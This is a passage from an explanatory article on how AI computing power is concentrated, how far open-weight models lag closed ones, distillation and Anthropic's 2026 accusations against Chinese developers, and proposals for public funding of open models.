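|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
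| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's total stock of chips is about 1,700 times the size of the cluster used for Olmo 3 32B. If they all worked on one job, those chips could have done the computation for Grok 4 in about six days, but OpenAI used roughly half its computing power to serve customers.

The estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain, because both companies also use their chips for other purposes, such as choosing what appears in Instagram feeds. But the five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100s, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch thinks were in operation worldwide. Other organizations probably had more than half of the world's AI chips, and many of those chips are available to rent.

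A few companies may come to hold most of the world's computing power. OpenAI's has been quadrupling each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total, and their computing power kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, they would have more than 80% after five years. Epoch presents this as an illustration, because chip production may not keep up with such growth. Scarcity has already raised costs for everyone else. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and an increase of that size would add more than $800,000 to the cost of training Olmo 3 32B.

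Chinese companies face a further obstacle because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Epoch's best guess in April 2026 was that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers had not changed much, and it expected export controls to keep the gap from narrowing over the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

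### How far open models are behind

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from these smaller companies, and they are only months behind the best closed models. In its latest measurement, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index had averaged four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model with a listed score, had 151.6 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

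Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its research on the subject, lists measurements of particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar study by the British government's AI testing institute.

| Date of result | What the researchers measured | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
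| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months | UK institute, reported by Semafor |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The later figures are higher, but most of them measure narrower skills than the earlier ones, so they don't prove that open models are falling further behind. The two general figures can be compared, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly between them.

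Public tests may also make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to the questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. If that applied to the four-month figure, the true lag would be closer to eight months. But the testers ran some open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, which may have lowered those models' scores. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to trail closed ones indefinitely, and warns that a single number does not show which abilities the models have.

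A lag of four to eight months is short given the ten-to-one difference in spending. This suggests that a large budget mostly buys an early lead, which the company has to keep paying to renew. The measurements can't show how much the followers' progress depends on the leaders, who do the expensive exploration and whose models the followers can learn from.

### Whose open models people download

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face download records to study who supplies open models. Their data covers 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They mostly counted downloads only in a model's first year, to avoid counting old software that repeatedly fetches the same model.

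Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell sharply. The share of developers outside the top 20 grew from about 20% to more than half, even when counting downloads of modified models towards whoever made the base model. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, individuals with no listed affiliation had 33.8% of downloads, international or online groups had 23.8%, Chinese organisations had 17.1% and American ones had 15.8%.

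Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the market shares. It equals 1 if one supplier has the whole market and 0.25 if four suppliers have a quarter each. The shares the paper lists for the ten most popular developers of recent models give an index of about 0.05, the same as for twenty equal suppliers, so by this measure the supply of open models is not concentrated.

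But the index is weak evidence of who can train a frontier model. The most popular developer in the recent period, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community that repackages other people's models for the program LM Studio. A tiny image classifier also counts the same as a huge language model in download totals. Only two of the ten most downloaded recent models, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, were near the frontier. Longpre and colleagues think DeepSeek and Qwen may be the start of a new consolidation.

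Fully open models from nonprofits are downloaded far less often than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late May 2025, Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million monthly downloads, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B.

### Learning from a rival's model

A developer can use distillation to avoid some of the cost of catching up. In its original sense, distillation means training a smaller model on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the larger model's finished answers, but they can collect many of these to use as training examples.

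Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much computing distillation saves. When researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on answers from DeepSeek's R1, the models reached scores on a set of mathematics problems that would otherwise have required at least hundreds of times as much pretraining. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the saving was only several-fold. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. Users who compared answers from GPT-5 with those from GPT-5 mini, which may have several times fewer weights, preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. From this patchy evidence, Epoch concludes that distillation could reduce the computation needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

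The saving shrinks as the student model gets smaller. Epoch lists the scores of R1 and four Qwen models trained on its answers:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
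| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests, so a developer could easily choose a test that makes distillation look better than it is. Distilled models also tend to contain less factual knowledge than their teachers. A developer who wants a model to reason well in many settings probably still needs reinforcement learning. A leading company can also stop others from distilling its best model by not selling access to it.

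### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic called distillation itself legitimate and noted that developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, but it objected to competitors distilling Claude secretly and against its terms of service.

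Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, telling two US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September it was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic inferred that a single campaign was behind the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt, which was designed to extract Claude's reasoning. It also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that DeepSeek had done so without telling its customers. Anthropic didn't know whether Moonshot had told its own.

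Two days before that report came out, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models since 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It said the United States was politicising an ordinary technique and trying to monopolise computing power, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the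 ladder".

The charge of double standards has some merit. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model. However, Moonshot gives away Kimi K2.5's weights, while Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from training on Claude's answers.

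Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the accused companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. A rough calculation suggests that the gain could be considerable. At about 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch uses for MiniMax, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens. That is more than a quarter of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3, and hundreds of times the 4 billion tokens that can be enough to teach an existing model to reason. But the exchanges may have been shorter, and much of their text may have been repetitive or useless.

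Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation that breaks their rules. Stopping it completely will be difficult, because developers can also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

Distillation limits how long a leader can stay ahead, but somebody has to build the stronger model first. If followers could copy everything immediately, companies would have less reason to pay for the original research.

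### Whether free weights spread power

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that openness would do little to reduce the power of the largest companies. They accept that the most open AI projects let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but point out that a few large corporations still hold the resources needed to build one from scratch or run one for many users. Even nonprofit projects usually rent their computing from those corporations. Companies that release models can also benefit from outside contributors' unpaid work and set the technical standards that everyone else follows.

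However, free weights create competition no matter who trained the model. In the earlier example, a company with half the market had to charge at least $4 per million tokens to recover its $500 million. If someone publishes the weights of an equally good model, any hosting company can download them and charge a little over $2. Korinek and Vipra write that the economically ideal price for a finished model is zero, since one person's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's. Habibi found that researchers became more active after Meta released LLaMA, which suggests that free weights have benefits beyond cheaper chatbots.

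The two sides are partly talking about different markets. Free weights make it cheaper to use and adapt a model, and open models lag only briefly, so nearly anyone can soon have abilities that only a few companies sold a few months before. Widder and colleagues are mainly concerned with who can build the next model, and the 2025 computing figures support them on that question. Their picture of a field run by a handful of large technology companies now looks less accurate in one respect, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all trained strong models with far smaller budgets. But Korinek and Vipra list Alibaba and Tencent among Moonshot's investors, so some newcomers still depend on larger companies for money.

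The case for free weights also depends on companies continuing to release them. In a study of companies' release decisions, Habibi found that a model 10 points ahead of the best existing open model on a 100-point test was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released. Large technology companies were more likely to release a model than other businesses. Habibi's theory is that a company weighs faster improvement, helped by outsiders, against immediate income from selling access. A company with many products that could use the model gains more from outside improvements, while a small one needs the income. A company that controlled nearly all the possible uses would gain little from outsiders, because its own resources would far exceed theirs.

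Recent decisions mostly fit this account. Meta's first LLaMA was well below the frontier, and Korinek and Vipra think Meta could matter in the market only by giving it away. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only through its own service. Epoch's index placed it above every open-weight model. Meta said it planned to publish open versions of its new models eventually.

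Alibaba has released the weights of most of its Qwen models but has kept the best ones closed since mid-2024, and by April 2026 it seemed to be moving further toward closed models. Baidu was committed to closed models until DeepSeek's success with R1 persuaded it to release the weights of ERNIE 4.5, though Epoch AI wasn't sure whether that model's successor would also be open.

Three companies are too few to test Habibi's theory, and all of them had other reasons for their choices. Still, a company that releases weights to catch up has a reason to stop releasing them once it has caught up. People who had built on its weights could keep the old models but would have to pay for the next generation themselves.

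### Public money

Tan and colleagues (2025) conclude that open source won't spread access to AI as it did to software unless governments provide the infrastructure. They argue that published weights are of little use to people who can't afford to run, adapt and update them.

They therefore want governments to pay for hosting and post-training as well as pretraining, and want publicly accountable bodies to run the systems. Several countries have tried parts of this. The BLOOM language model was trained on a French public supercomputer, and Sweden funded GPT-SW3, partly because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish. The US National Deep Inference Fabric runs open-weight models so researchers can study their inner workings without buying hardware.

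Tan and colleagues reply to people who would rather regulate private companies that regulation can prevent harm but doesn't give anybody access to a model. They answer the objection that the market already provides cheap or free models by pointing out that a company can withdraw its service or change its licence at any time. They take the risk of waste and political capture more seriously, but cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope as successful public projects. Hubble is a mixed example, because it was launched with a misshapen mirror that astronauts later had to correct.

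Korinek and Vipra suggest measures that would cost governments less, including public datasets, common technical standards that make it easier to switch between models, and closer scrutiny when large technology companies buy or invest in AI start-ups. These measures might keep existing competitors in the market, but a new competitor would still need money for a training run.

Governments have so far offered much less than the leading companies spend. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for a project led by the Allen Institute (Ai2) to build fully open models for scientific research. Nvidia is providing slightly more than half. If all of the money went on GPUs at $2 an hour, it would buy 76 million GPU-hours, enough to repeat the whole Olmo 3 project, including experiments, about nine times. It would cover less than a third of the estimated cost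 of Grok 4's final training run. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $152 million about every 27 hours.

This is still a great deal of money for a group like the Allen Institute. It could pay for larger fully open models than Olmo 3 and for the repeated runs researchers need to test a change to a training recipe, but not for a frontier model, let alone several generations of them.

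Governments sometimes spend on that scale. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside more than $50 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, about as much as OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. Tan and colleagues mention proposals for an "Airbus for AI", in which several countries would share the cost of a joint developer. Ten countries each contributing $5 billion a year could match OpenAI's 2026 budget, but that budget was about three times what OpenAI spent in 2025.
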